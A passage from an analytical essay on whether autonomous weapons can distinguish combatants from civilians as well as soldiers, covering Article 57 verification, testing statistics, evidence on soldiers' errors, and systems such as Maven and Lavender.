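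Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work in jobs such as cleaner or secretary. He supposes that proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, since it does less harm.

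One might object that the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, whereas the drone singles her out and shoots her. Wood replies that in law only people carry out attacks. The drone is executing a process that a person started and directed at the headquarters.

Fewer civilians die than with the bomb, but this comparison is persuasive only because the headquarters is itself a military objective, which the attacker could have destroyed with everyone in it. A drone searching a district for fighters has no such building to aim at. If it shoots a farmer there, no person has checked whether that farmer was a lawful target.

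Sari was not replying to Wood, but his analysis explains why this matters. The duty in Article 57 to verify a target applies to the specific person or object that the attacker is about to strike, and not to a category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. He divides verification into four tasks:

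- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding what the target is in law
- confirming that the person or object about to be struck is the one to which all this applies

With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance which categories are lawful targets. The weapon gathers and assesses some of the information, and it alone confirms that what it is about to strike belongs to one of those categories. The ICRC's 2026 position requires the user to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating the weapon. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target at that point, because the weapon has not yet found one.

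He does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible, but it does not require them never to be wrong, and he finds nothing in it that reserves all of these tasks for people. Still, on his analysis, whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the machine's accuracy. Wood is right that the law does not generally require machines to perform as well as humans. But if a soldier could feasibly have checked the farmer before the drone fired, human performance is relevant under Article 57.

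### What would a test need?

To measure a weapon's false-positive rate, testers would have to present it with protected people, or realistic stand-ins, and count how many it would attack. Suppose it makes no mistakes in 300 trials. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or slightly under 5%, so the testers could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. If the weapon made a single mistake, the testers would need about 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

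The error rate worth testing for depends on how widely the army plans to use the weapon. At a rate of 1%, 95 out of 9,500 protected people would die. An army that wanted fewer than ten deaths would need a rate of about 0.1%, which requires the longer test.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred pictures of the same farmer in the same field amount to little more than one trial, and so do tests of 300 identical drones on him, because the drones all run the same software. In war, soldiers' mistakes vary somewhat from person to person, but if the software classifies a local style of coat as a uniform, every drone will make that mistake.

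The test conditions also have to resemble those of the war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly split one set of data at random, using part to train the software and the rest to test it. This only measures how the software handles more of the same material. Colijn and Podar warn that accuracy can fall as a war goes on, for example when an army changes its uniforms. Their white paper includes no measurements of this, but testers could check for it by using places, seasons and clothing that the developers had never seen. Testers should include difficult cases such as armed shepherds, medics and wounded soldiers. They should also fix the decision threshold beforehand and report the hit rate, because otherwise a weapon could pass by hardly ever firing.

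To show that a machine does better than soldiers, researchers would have to test both on the same scenes. Trabucco and Heller complained in 2022 that nobody had compared the two systematically, and proposed a research programme to do it. For each rule of IHL, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires. They would measure how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, and estimate how much each could improve. They would then work out in which situations each is likely to do better.

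One of their scenarios involves women cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To avoid shooting them, an attacker must recognise their clothes as civilian and see that they wear no insignia. He must also realise that they are cutting grass rather than digging fighting positions, and holding sickles rather than rifles. American soldiers in Afghanistan got this wrong in a real case, killing one person and injuring four, all aged between six and 17.

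Results for separate situations would be more useful to a commander than a single accuracy score. But the programme measures ability without accounting for how certain a machine must be before it fires, so a machine could appear to recognise people better only because it held its fire more often. Trabucco and Heller also suggest limiting machines to categories of target that are lawful beyond question. A weapon set to attack only tanks may still mistake a tractor for one, so this limit would not guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction, although they say it essentially would.

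### Weapons reviews and certification

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, and it does not require states to compare the weapon with soldiers or publish their findings. If Wood is right that lawfulness depends on where and how an army uses a weapon, a useful review would have to specify those conditions. States would also need to repeat the review when engineers retrain the software, because earlier trials tested a different classifier.

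Heller favours what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target or class of targets and then make sure that the weapon can complete the mission at least as well as human soldiers. He prefers this to meaningful human control, the disputed standard that many states and campaigners want. A common version requires a person to understand the situation around the target, have time to deliberate and be able to stop the attack. Heller argues that someone supervising a weapon in battle faces many of the same pressures as a soldier and also trusts the weapon too much, whereas people who certify it beforehand have time to think.

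Calm deliberation is an advantage when people set a threshold or decide where a weapon may operate. But the certifiers will never see the people the weapon attacks, and any mistake they make will affect every copy of it. The standard "at least as well as human soldiers" also doesn't specify which soldiers, or how often the army will use the weapon. The machine of equal ability in the example might well be certified, even though it would attack more protected people than the soldier did if the army sent it out ten times as often. To prevent that, the certificate would have to limit how many of the weapons the army could use, where and for how long, as well as how often they could be wrong.

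## How well do human soldiers distinguish?

Heller would certify an autonomous weapon once it performs at least as well as human soldiers, but there is no agreed figure for how well soldiers perform. Researchers can't calculate a soldier's false-positive rate without knowing how many protected people he met and rightly left alone, but armies at best count the people they hit. The available evidence comes from surveys of troops, studies of civilian casualties, and shooting experiments on soldiers and police officers.

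### What did American troops in Iraq report?

Arkin's main survey evidence about soldiers comes from Mental Health Advisory Team IV, which the US Army Surgeon General's office sent to Iraq in 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked there from 28 August to 3 October, mainly to assess the troops' mental health. For the first time, commanders had also asked for questions about ethical conduct, to help them improve training. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

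About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants, which the survey defined as unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers next to those from a second survey a year later. Its figures leave out the marines, so they don't match the combined 10%.

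| Answer | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

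In the 2006 survey, 17% of soldiers and 17% of marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, according to a summary by the advocacy group Human Rights First. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the acting Surgeon General said that troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them. She may have been referring to torture, since the survey found that some troops did mistreat noncombatants.

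The survey answers are evidence of wilful mistreatment, most of it much less serious than killing, since a soldier who kicks a man for no reason usually knows that the man is a noncombatant. They don't measure how well the troops recognised civilians. The survey was also bound to miss many honest mistakes, because a soldier who shot a farmer and still believes the man was a fighter would not report harming a civilian.

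The 17% figure is the most relevant to misidentification. A soldier who suspects every civilian of being an insurgent may need less evidence to decide that someone is a target. But a questionnaire doesn't show how he behaves at a checkpoint, and "treated as insurgents" could mean searching people at gunpoint or shooting them.

Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. This fits Arkin's argument, but the survey found a similar difference for soldiers who had seen heavy combat and for those with signs of a mental health problem, and many soldiers probably belonged to more than one of these groups. Warner and colleagues studied a single brigade more closely and found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it after they controlled for combat. The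 same could be true of anger, because soldiers in the worst fighting have more reason to be angry but also search more houses and meet more hostile people. Removing the anger would therefore not necessarily halve the mistreatment.

### How often is mistaken identity the cause?

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), did much of the American military's research on civilian casualties. On CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, he names the two main causes as misidentification and collateral damage, in which forces attack a valid target and also hit civilians nearby. Misidentification accounts for at least half of civilian deaths, according to the estimates Heller cites.

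Those estimates are rough because the records behind them are poor. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, says reliable numbers for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. An earlier military study with the same main title (2010) described its data as ranging "from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". Its statistics sort casualties by type of incident, such as air attacks and direct fire, which doesn't separate mistaken identity from harm to bystanders because both can happen in either type.

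The American legal study *Mistakes in War* (2024) distinguishes more finely between misidentified targets, failures to notice that civilians were present, and cases in which a civilian entered the target area after the weapon's release. A better classifier of people would help most with the first category. In the second, the attacker may never have seen the person.

The military has also missed many deaths. It counted 1,417 civilians killed by airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but The New York Times found hundreds of uncounted deaths and showed that officials had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation. Misidentifications may be especially easy to miss, because a farmer killed by mistake may be recorded as a fighter, whereas children killed by a bomb aimed at a fighter are obviously civilians. The true share of misidentifications could therefore be higher than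 the estimates.

### When do soldiers make these mistakes?

Lewis's history of the two wars shows how much identification depends on the enemy's behaviour. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces mostly faced a uniformed army with military equipment, generally away from civilian areas. This made identification easier, although some Iraqi fighters wore no uniform and the army also used human shields. In Afghanistan, the enemy hid among villagers, so American forces relied more on signs that somebody was about to attack them. In July 2002, the crew of an AC-130 gunship saw gunfire from the ground at Deh Rawud, mistook it for an attack and fired back in self-defence, hitting a wedding party.

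During the later insurgency in Iraq, most of the civilian casualties that soldiers caused happened in "escalation of force" incidents at checkpoints and around convoys. In these incidents, soldiers give a driver increasingly forceful warnings and may shoot if the car keeps coming. Lewis counts more than 500 civilian casualties from these incidents in the first half of 2005, eight times the highest figure for a comparable period in Afghanistan. He warns that traffic, roads and the location of troops also differed between the two countries.

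Some of these drivers may not have seen or understood the warnings. Arkin's point about self-preservation applies here, because a soldier who waited for certainty risked being killed by a car bomb. If a very large number of cars passed the checkpoints, even a false-positive rate far below 1% could have produced 500 casualties, so that total does not show that soldiers were bad at recognising harmless drivers.

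### Does fear make people shoot the wrong person?

Waiting for a clearer view can be dangerous even for someone who is already aiming. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects pointing a gun at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it, aim and fire. Officers already aiming at the suspect took 380 milliseconds to shoot after he began to move. An officer who waits for the movement is therefore likely to fire second, so people who fear for their lives have a reason to shoot on weaker evidence.

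Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested how anxiety affects police officers' decisions to shoot. They showed officers videos of suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered, and sometimes switched on a cannon that shot back with plastic pellets. When the cannon was on, officers shot surrendering suspects more often because they had become more inclined to shoot in general. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, reports that officers' self-rated anxiety more than doubled in experiments with this cannon, from 3.13 to 7.09.

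When most people present are protected, a soldier who becomes slightly readier to shoot can attack many more of them. The soldier in the earlier invented example attacked 90% of lawful targets and 4% of protected people. Suppose fear makes him readier to shoot, so that he attacks 95% of lawful targets, but he is still equally able to tell the two groups apart. He then attacks about 8% of protected people. That is two or three more of the 50 lawful targets and about 40 more of the 950 protected people.

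However, a 2024 experiment on military personnel, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, did not find that fear increased such errors. Participants had to tell friends from foes, sometimes under the threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond faster and with less confidence, but they distinguished friends from foes as well as without it. Unclear images made them worse at telling the two apart and also readier to shoot, so they fired on more enemies but also on more friends.

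Both experiments suggest that people act faster under threat. The results differ on whether this leads to more wrongful shots, possibly because the tasks were different or the threats were not equally frightening. For a comparison with machines, the effect of poor images matters at least as much as the effect of fear, because a machine feels no fear but also has to work with unclear images. Its designers must decide what it does when it cannot tell whether someone is a lawful target.

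### Tiredness and racial bias

Soldiers in war are often short of sleep, which may affect recognition even when it doesn't affect their aim. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* summarises a 2019 experiment by Smith and colleagues on 15 soldiers, who made more errors in a demanding friend-or-foe task after a night with only two hours for sleep. They hit enemy targets as accurately as before, even after a second such night, so an army that tested tired soldiers only on a shooting range could miss the problem.

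Other results are less clear. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, a 2026 study that included shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions, did not find the expected effect of sleep loss. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* found that a day and a half without sleep did not reduce shooting accuracy, but that is weak evidence about choosing whom to shoot. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes a survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan that linked insufficient sleep to accidents and mistakes of all kinds. A machine would not get tired, so it should have some advantage late in a long operation, but these studies do not show how large.

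Prejudice is another possible source of error. Joshua Correll and colleagues designed a video game in which players must shoot armed men and spare men holding harmless objects such as phones. Players from the general public were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black than if he was white. The researchers later tested police officers, who showed a similar bias in their reaction times but much less in their decisions about whether to shoot. The officers were also better than the public at telling armed men from unarmed ones, which suggests that training or experience helps.

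Statistics from real shootings are harder to interpret. *Pulling away from the trigger* cites a finding that young Black men were nine times more likely than other Americans to be killed by police in 2016. The comparison does not separate the effect of race from those of age and sex, or mistaken shootings from others.

It is also unclear how such a bias would appear in a foreign war. Nearly every driver at a checkpoint in Iraq was Iraqi, so a prejudice against Iraqis would have made soldiers readier to shoot at all drivers rather than at one group of them. The 17% who wanted to treat every noncombatant as an insurgent may be a sign of this, but the survey did not test it.

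### How far do the experiments apply to war?

Error rates from a laboratory are poor estimates of error rates in combat. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers fired in about 40% of the cases where they should have held back, and the rate was high whether or not they were mentally tired beforehand. The task was repetitive and nearly always required a shot, so they got into the habit of pulling the trigger. On patrol, soldiers usually meet far more people they must not shoot than people they may. The virtual-reality study had a similar problem. According to the paper, participants may have learned that the characters often carried guns, and it recommends adding characters with harmless objects such as phones.

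The police experiments also test a simpler judgement than the one many soldiers have to make. An officer at close range has to judge whether somebody is about to attack, and a gun in the person's hand is strong evidence. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger but must not shoot a villager who keeps a rifle to protect his sheep, and he may have to tell them apart from several hundred metres away. People who are good at spotting guns could therefore still be bad at telling combatants from armed civilians.

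These experiments also leave out influences present in combat, such as orders, intelligence reports, other soldiers and the recent death of a friend, which could make errors more or less common. For example, a second soldier might notice that the supposed fighter is a child, or might mistakenly shout "gun" and convince everyone else. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can impair judgement than of how often soldiers make mistakes in combat.

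### What have training and stricter rules achieved?

Arkin's second premise is that training will not stop soldiers from breaking the laws of war. Warner and colleagues offer some evidence against this premise. After the 2007 survey, the American commander in central Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Their leaders ran sessions of 60 to 90 minutes based on clips from war films, including a scene from *Black Hawk Down* about deciding whether a child is an enemy combatant. The researchers then surveyed 421 randomly chosen soldiers from one brigade and compared their answers with those of 397 soldiers from the same brigade surveyed before the training.

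The share of soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a colleague for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. These are large changes for about an hour of discussion, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and fighting in Iraq was declining at the time. The soldiers had also just heard from their commanders which answers were right, so they may have become less willing to admit misconduct. The results concern only deliberate mistreatment, and the study did not test whether soldiers became better at recognising civilians.

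The best evidence on mistakes comes from Afghanistan, where early attempts to prevent them failed. In an article quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis wrote that between 2006 and 2009 American forces would investigate an incident, change their guidance and promise that it would not happen again, but similar incidents followed. After an attack at Bala Balouk in May 2009, commanders made a much more sustained effort. They tracked civilian casualties systematically, asked troops to show "tactical patience" where they could, and had them rehearse checkpoint procedures and difficult real cases before deployment. Previously, many units had received little more than a legal briefing.

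Civilian casualties caused by the international force then fell, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, with no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent increase in the force's own casualties. If soldiers had only raised their decision threshold, they would have let more fighters go, and some of those fighters should have killed soldiers. But a soldier who waits can also see more, so waiting may have helped soldiers tell fighters from civilians. Some of the earlier shots may also have had little military value.

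The military was assessing its own reforms. Several things also changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one measure achieved, and the figures combine misidentification with collateral damage. But the episode does show that soldiers' performance can change. Comparing a new weapon with the troops of 2007 would be an easier test than comparing it with the troops of 2011.

Armed forces also fail to pass on what they have learned. Lewis found that lessons about checkpoints in Iraq had apparently not reached the forces in Afghanistan, and that lessons about air attacks in Afghanistan had not reached NATO members fighting in Libya in 2011. Corrections could spread more reliably in software, since engineers can install them on every machine at once, but a correction made for one country might cause new errors in another.

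### Do remote operators make fewer mistakes?

Drone crews are a useful test of how much fear and haste matter, because they are out of danger and their aircraft can often watch a place for hours. If fear and haste caused most misidentifications, these crews should make far fewer.

Lewis concluded that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were "ten times more likely to result in civilian casualties" than attacks by manned aircraft, according to Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international relations. Common Dreams (2013) reports that he used military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The rate is per engagement, so the difference is not simply due to a larger number of drone attacks.

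The result does not show that remote crews are ten times worse at recognising civilians, because it counts civilians hit near a valid target as well as people misidentified as fighters. Drones may also have flown different missions from manned aircraft, perhaps attacking more often in villages or against people without uniforms. The pilots of manned aircraft were fairly safe from insurgents on the ground, so the result does not compare frightened crews with crews who had nothing to fear.

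Even so, the finding counts against the idea that removing danger is enough to protect civilians. Duck of Minerva suggests that drones have disadvantages too. Crews have a narrow view, like looking through a straw, and delays can prevent them from aborting an attack at the last moment. It suggests that how forces use the weapons matters even more.

Crews can also misjudge a scene they have watched calmly. In January 2015, an American drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages whose presence the attackers had not detected. A report on the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians cited "confirmation bias", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties*. Confirmation bias is much like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin attributes to people under stress, but the drone's operators were in no danger from the car they were watching.

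Remote crews often support troops who are in danger, which can bring back some of the pressure of combat. If a patrol reports that armed men are closing in, the crew may have to choose between striking without a clear view and waiting while the patrol risks attack. An autonomous drone's programmers would have to decide in advance how to weigh those risks, and the drone would depend on the same report from the patrol.

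## How accurate is machine recognition in war?

An autonomous drone can watch a village through the same camera as a human crew. Where the crew sees a man in a field, the drone's software starts with a grid of numbers for the pixels and has to work out from them whether there is anything to attack. Engineers usually divide the work into four steps:

1. In detection, the software finds a patch of the image that probably contains something of interest and draws a box around it. It may miss a man under a tree, or draw a box around a warm rock.
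2. In classification, it assigns the contents of the box to a class, such as person, lorry or tank, and gives a number for how certain it is. It may also look for a rifle or a particular posture.
3. In tracking, it links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a man who walks behind a wall and comes out again still counts as one man. If two men cross paths, the software may swap them and attribute one man's rifle to the other.
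4. Finally, it compares what it has tracked with the target profile that people loaded beforehand, for example "a person carrying a rifle inside this area". If the two match, the weapon attacks.

Distance limits how well the second step works. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At 300 metres the picture spans about 346 metres, which leaves five or six pixels for each metre. A spade and a rifle are each about a metre long, so both appear as a streak of about six pixels. If the camera zooms in to six degrees, each metre gets about 60 pixels, which may be enough to tell them apart in good light. But the picture then covers a strip only 31 metres wide, and the man's children may be outside it.

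Watching for longer can raise or lower the chance of a wrongful attack. Suppose the software checks the man once a second for a minute, with a 1% chance each time of mistaking the spade for a rifle. If the looks were independent and a single mistake were enough to trigger an attack, the chance of a wrongful attack would be 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. Designers could nearly eliminate that risk by requiring most of the looks to agree. But real looks aren't independent. If the handle resembles a barrel from one angle, it will resemble one in every frame until the man or the drone moves.

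### What can a camera show?

A camera can show a person, a weapon-shaped object and a posture such as kneeling, but not whether the person belongs to an armed group, what they do for it or why they are kneeling. Recognition software therefore has to rely on proxies, measurable features that tend to go with being a lawful target.

| What the attacker needs to know | What software can measure | Protected people who may match |
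|---|---|---|
| Does he belong to the enemy's army? | Camouflage clothing, a helmet | Medics, chaplains, civilians in surplus army clothes |
| Does he fight for a group without uniforms? | A rifle, phone calls to known fighters | Armed shepherds, a fighter's brother or landlord |
| Is he taking a direct part in hostilities? | Digging or kneeling beside a road | Farmers, repair crews |

How well a proxy works depends heavily on where the army uses it. Hardly any civilians drive tanks, so recognising a tank's shape is nearly enough to identify a military objective. Rifles are a much weaker proxy where many civilians carry them. If all 50 fighters in a district of 1,000 people carried rifles, and so did 100 of the civilians, even a perfect rifle detector would pick out 150 people, two thirds of them protected.

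In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The US military's Project Maven, which develops recognition software for drone video, had no part in the strike. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes a project member who believed the software would have saved those ten people if the military had adopted it sooner. Software that noticed children near the car might have stopped the strike. But the crew also believed that the driver, who worked for an aid group, was a terrorist, and detecting cars and people would not have corrected that belief.

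When software presents its proxies to an officer as a finding, the officer may struggle to question them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the officer then applies the law to "a representation of the situation that they have no means of testing". An autonomous weapon attacks without an officer who might doubt that representation.

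### Why does accuracy fall outside the test?

Some lawyers have thought that machines had largely solved recognition. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, wrote that the observation and recognition abilities of machines "may now surpass those of humans". He still thought autonomous weapons were unlawful at the time, because machines lacked judgement. The works he cites include studies of software that detects skin and breast cancer, a report on an image-recognition contest, and a company's description of its own scanner for hidden weapons.

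Accuracy results from settings such as breast-cancer screening are poor guides to a battlefield. Hospitals X-ray patients who are standing still, using broadly similar equipment, and a biopsy can later show whether the software was right. In war, the light, the distance and the people change. Many people try not to be seen, some try to deceive sensors, and often nobody finds out afterwards who they were.

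Colijn and Podar use "data drift" to mean a mismatch between the data engineers used to train and test a system and the conditions of its use. They also describe a broader "model drift", in which the right answer for a given picture changes. For example, if a government widens its legal definition of a fighter, unchanged software will start giving wrong answers by the new standard.

Moving a system from one war to another creates similar problems. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It cites a March 2026 report that Ukraine was giving allies' AI models access to its battlefield data. Those data would be valuable to a country expecting to fight Russian armour on similar ground, but much less useful in a desert town where fighters wear the same clothes as shopkeepers.

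Engineers also need labelled examples, and for people these are scarce. They can photograph a tank from hundreds of angles, but they have far fewer pictures of medics under fire or children carrying rifles. The label for a man in ordinary clothes may be a guess. If an analyst decides that he is a fighter and a strike kills him, the footage may enter the training data with that label. Software trained on such labels will reproduce the analyst's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will count those mistakes as correct answers.

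The certainty that a weapon's software assigns to an identification can also be misleading. Arkin's ethical governor permits an attack only if this certainty reaches a threshold, and the threshold is useful only if the certainty is well calibrated. If it is, then of 100 people whom the software labels combatants with a certainty of 0.95, about 95 are combatants. Calibration can fail even when the software distinguishes combatants from other people as well as it did before.

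Suppose engineers trained and calibrated the software on footage in which half the people were fighters. A certainty of 0.95 then means that the features it found are 19 times as common among fighters as among protected people (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Suppose an army then sends the weapon to a town where only one person in 20 is a fighter, so there are 19 protected people for every fighter. The two ratios cancel, and someone the software rates at 0.95 is as likely to be protected as to be a fighter. He would still pass a threshold of 0.9. Engineers could correct the certainty if they knew the proportion of fighters in the town, but an army seldom knows this.

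### How did Maven compare with soldiers?

Project Maven offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, though much of it is old. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, when surveillance aircraft were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. The project's first aim, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, was to automate the analysis of that video.

The first algorithms went to special operations forces that year to identify objects in video from small ScanEagle drones. The team refined the software six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Updating this often fixes errors quickly but leaves little time to retest each version.

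Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus's account of Manson's book. Over time, with help from a Maven contractor, they found it sometimes useful for detecting people and vehicles. During one American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of the software's detections at that stage were wrong. A system can find people whom humans miss and still raise many false alarms, particularly if its designers set a low threshold for reporting a detection. That may be acceptable when an analyst checks each alarm, but it would be disastrous in a weapon that fired at whatever it detected.

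The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later tested Maven's software for targeting. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first such exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open on an American base. After a later exercise, an Army colonel said that AI had cut the time for some targeting decisions from as long as five hours to one hour and improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army was assessing its own exercise, and the assessment covered people working with the software, not the software alone.

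In 2024, Bloomberg reported results from tests with the same corps that compared Maven with human analysts. Maven's software looks for military equipment such as tanks and aircraft. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. Its training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

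The gap is large, and it counts against Winter's suggestion that machines might already have overtaken people, at least for that software and those tests. It also undermines a Maven team member's claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But the two percentages don't show how often the analysts or the software mistook a harmless object for a target, so they can't be converted into the d′ scores used earlier to measure discriminating ability. The tests also covered recognition of equipment, not people, and the software has improved since then. The results are evidence that early systems fell short of their promise, but they don't measure what a weapon could do in 2026.

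More recent figures for Maven mostly describe its speed. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and about 5,000 afterwards. A single team working around the clock on 5,000 targets would have about 17 seconds for each. In practice many teams share the work, but Manson thinks people are losing the ability to cross-check what the system produces. One officer described approving its conclusions in quick succession.

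Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still approves each target. But the faster that person has to work, the more the result depends on the software's error rate.

### What is known about Lavender?

The most disputed error rate in this debate is that of Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because officers decide on the strikes. It draws inferences from data about people rather than from camera images of the scene at the moment of attack.

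Most of the public information comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from anonymous intelligence officers. The army had previously reserved such assassinations for senior operatives after a thorough assessment, according to Fortune (2024), but the investigation described a much less selective programme after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that The Guardian, with which +972 had shared its accounts, reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets.

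According to a passage from the investigation reproduced by iSideWith, a website about political issues, the error rate came from a manual check by intelligence staff of a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that the system was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically, about two weeks into the war.

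In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man.

The 10% is a share of the people Lavender marked, not a false-positive rate, which would be a share of all the protected people in Gaza. If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have had no affiliation with Hamas. Gaza had a little over two million inhabitants, so 3,700 wrongly marked people would correspond to a false-positive rate of less than 0.2%. An army could therefore describe the same performance as either "90% accurate" or "more than 99.8% accurate".

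If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7% and 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on the list. A more serious problem is that the checkers may have counted a person as correctly identified if he had any affiliation with Hamas. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so an affiliated person might have been a clerk. On the ICRC's reading of the law, such a person is a lawful target only if he has a continuous combat function or is taking a direct part in hostilities at the time. More than 10% of the people on the list may therefore have been protected.

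The army disputed much of this. It rejected "outright" the claim that its tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also said that the tools' output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover observes that the army did not deny that Lavender existed.

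The British defence think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute) points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the systems. It nevertheless judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In an Opinio Juris article, the scholars Renic and Schwarz go further, arguing that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". If they are right, comparing Lavender's error rate with an analyst's misses part of the harm, because analysts working by hand could never have produced so long a list.

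The alleged practice is also hard to classify as either a wilful violation or an honest mistake. An officer who approves a strike on a man Lavender has wrongly marked may sincerely believe the man is a fighter. But if the allegations are true, his commanders knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and chose not to look for the errors. The Article 57 duty to verify targets applies to that choice.

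### Do autonomous drones choose people as targets?

Unlike Lavender, some drones in current wars can attack without an officer approving each target. Human Rights Watch lists several AI-enabled weapons that it regards as autonomous, including Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Zala Lancet, Israel's Harpy and SkyStriker, and the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which forces allied with one of Libya's governments reportedly used. For the Saker Scout, it cites a 2023 Forbes article that said Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian forces without human oversight.

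The label "AI drone" also covers machines that only follow a target a person has chosen. Commonly, a pilot judges whether a target is lawful and selects it on a screen. Software then keeps the drone on course for the last part of its flight, so that it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. A drone that searches an area and matches what it finds against a target profile has to distinguish lawful targets as well as track them. A manufacturer's hit rate for the pilot-guided kind would measure how well it follows a vehicle or a person, not how well it tells soldiers from civilians.

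It is harder to establish whether any of these weapons has selected people on its own. The clearest suggestion that one has comes from the 2021 report by UN experts on Libya that Human Rights Watch cites for the Kargu-2. The experts described drones and autonomous weapons hunting down retreating troops, but did not make clear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously in those attacks or whom it hit. Even if it did attack soldiers without a human decision, this would not show that it had distinguished them from civilians, because a drone that attacked everyone on a road would also hit retreating troops.

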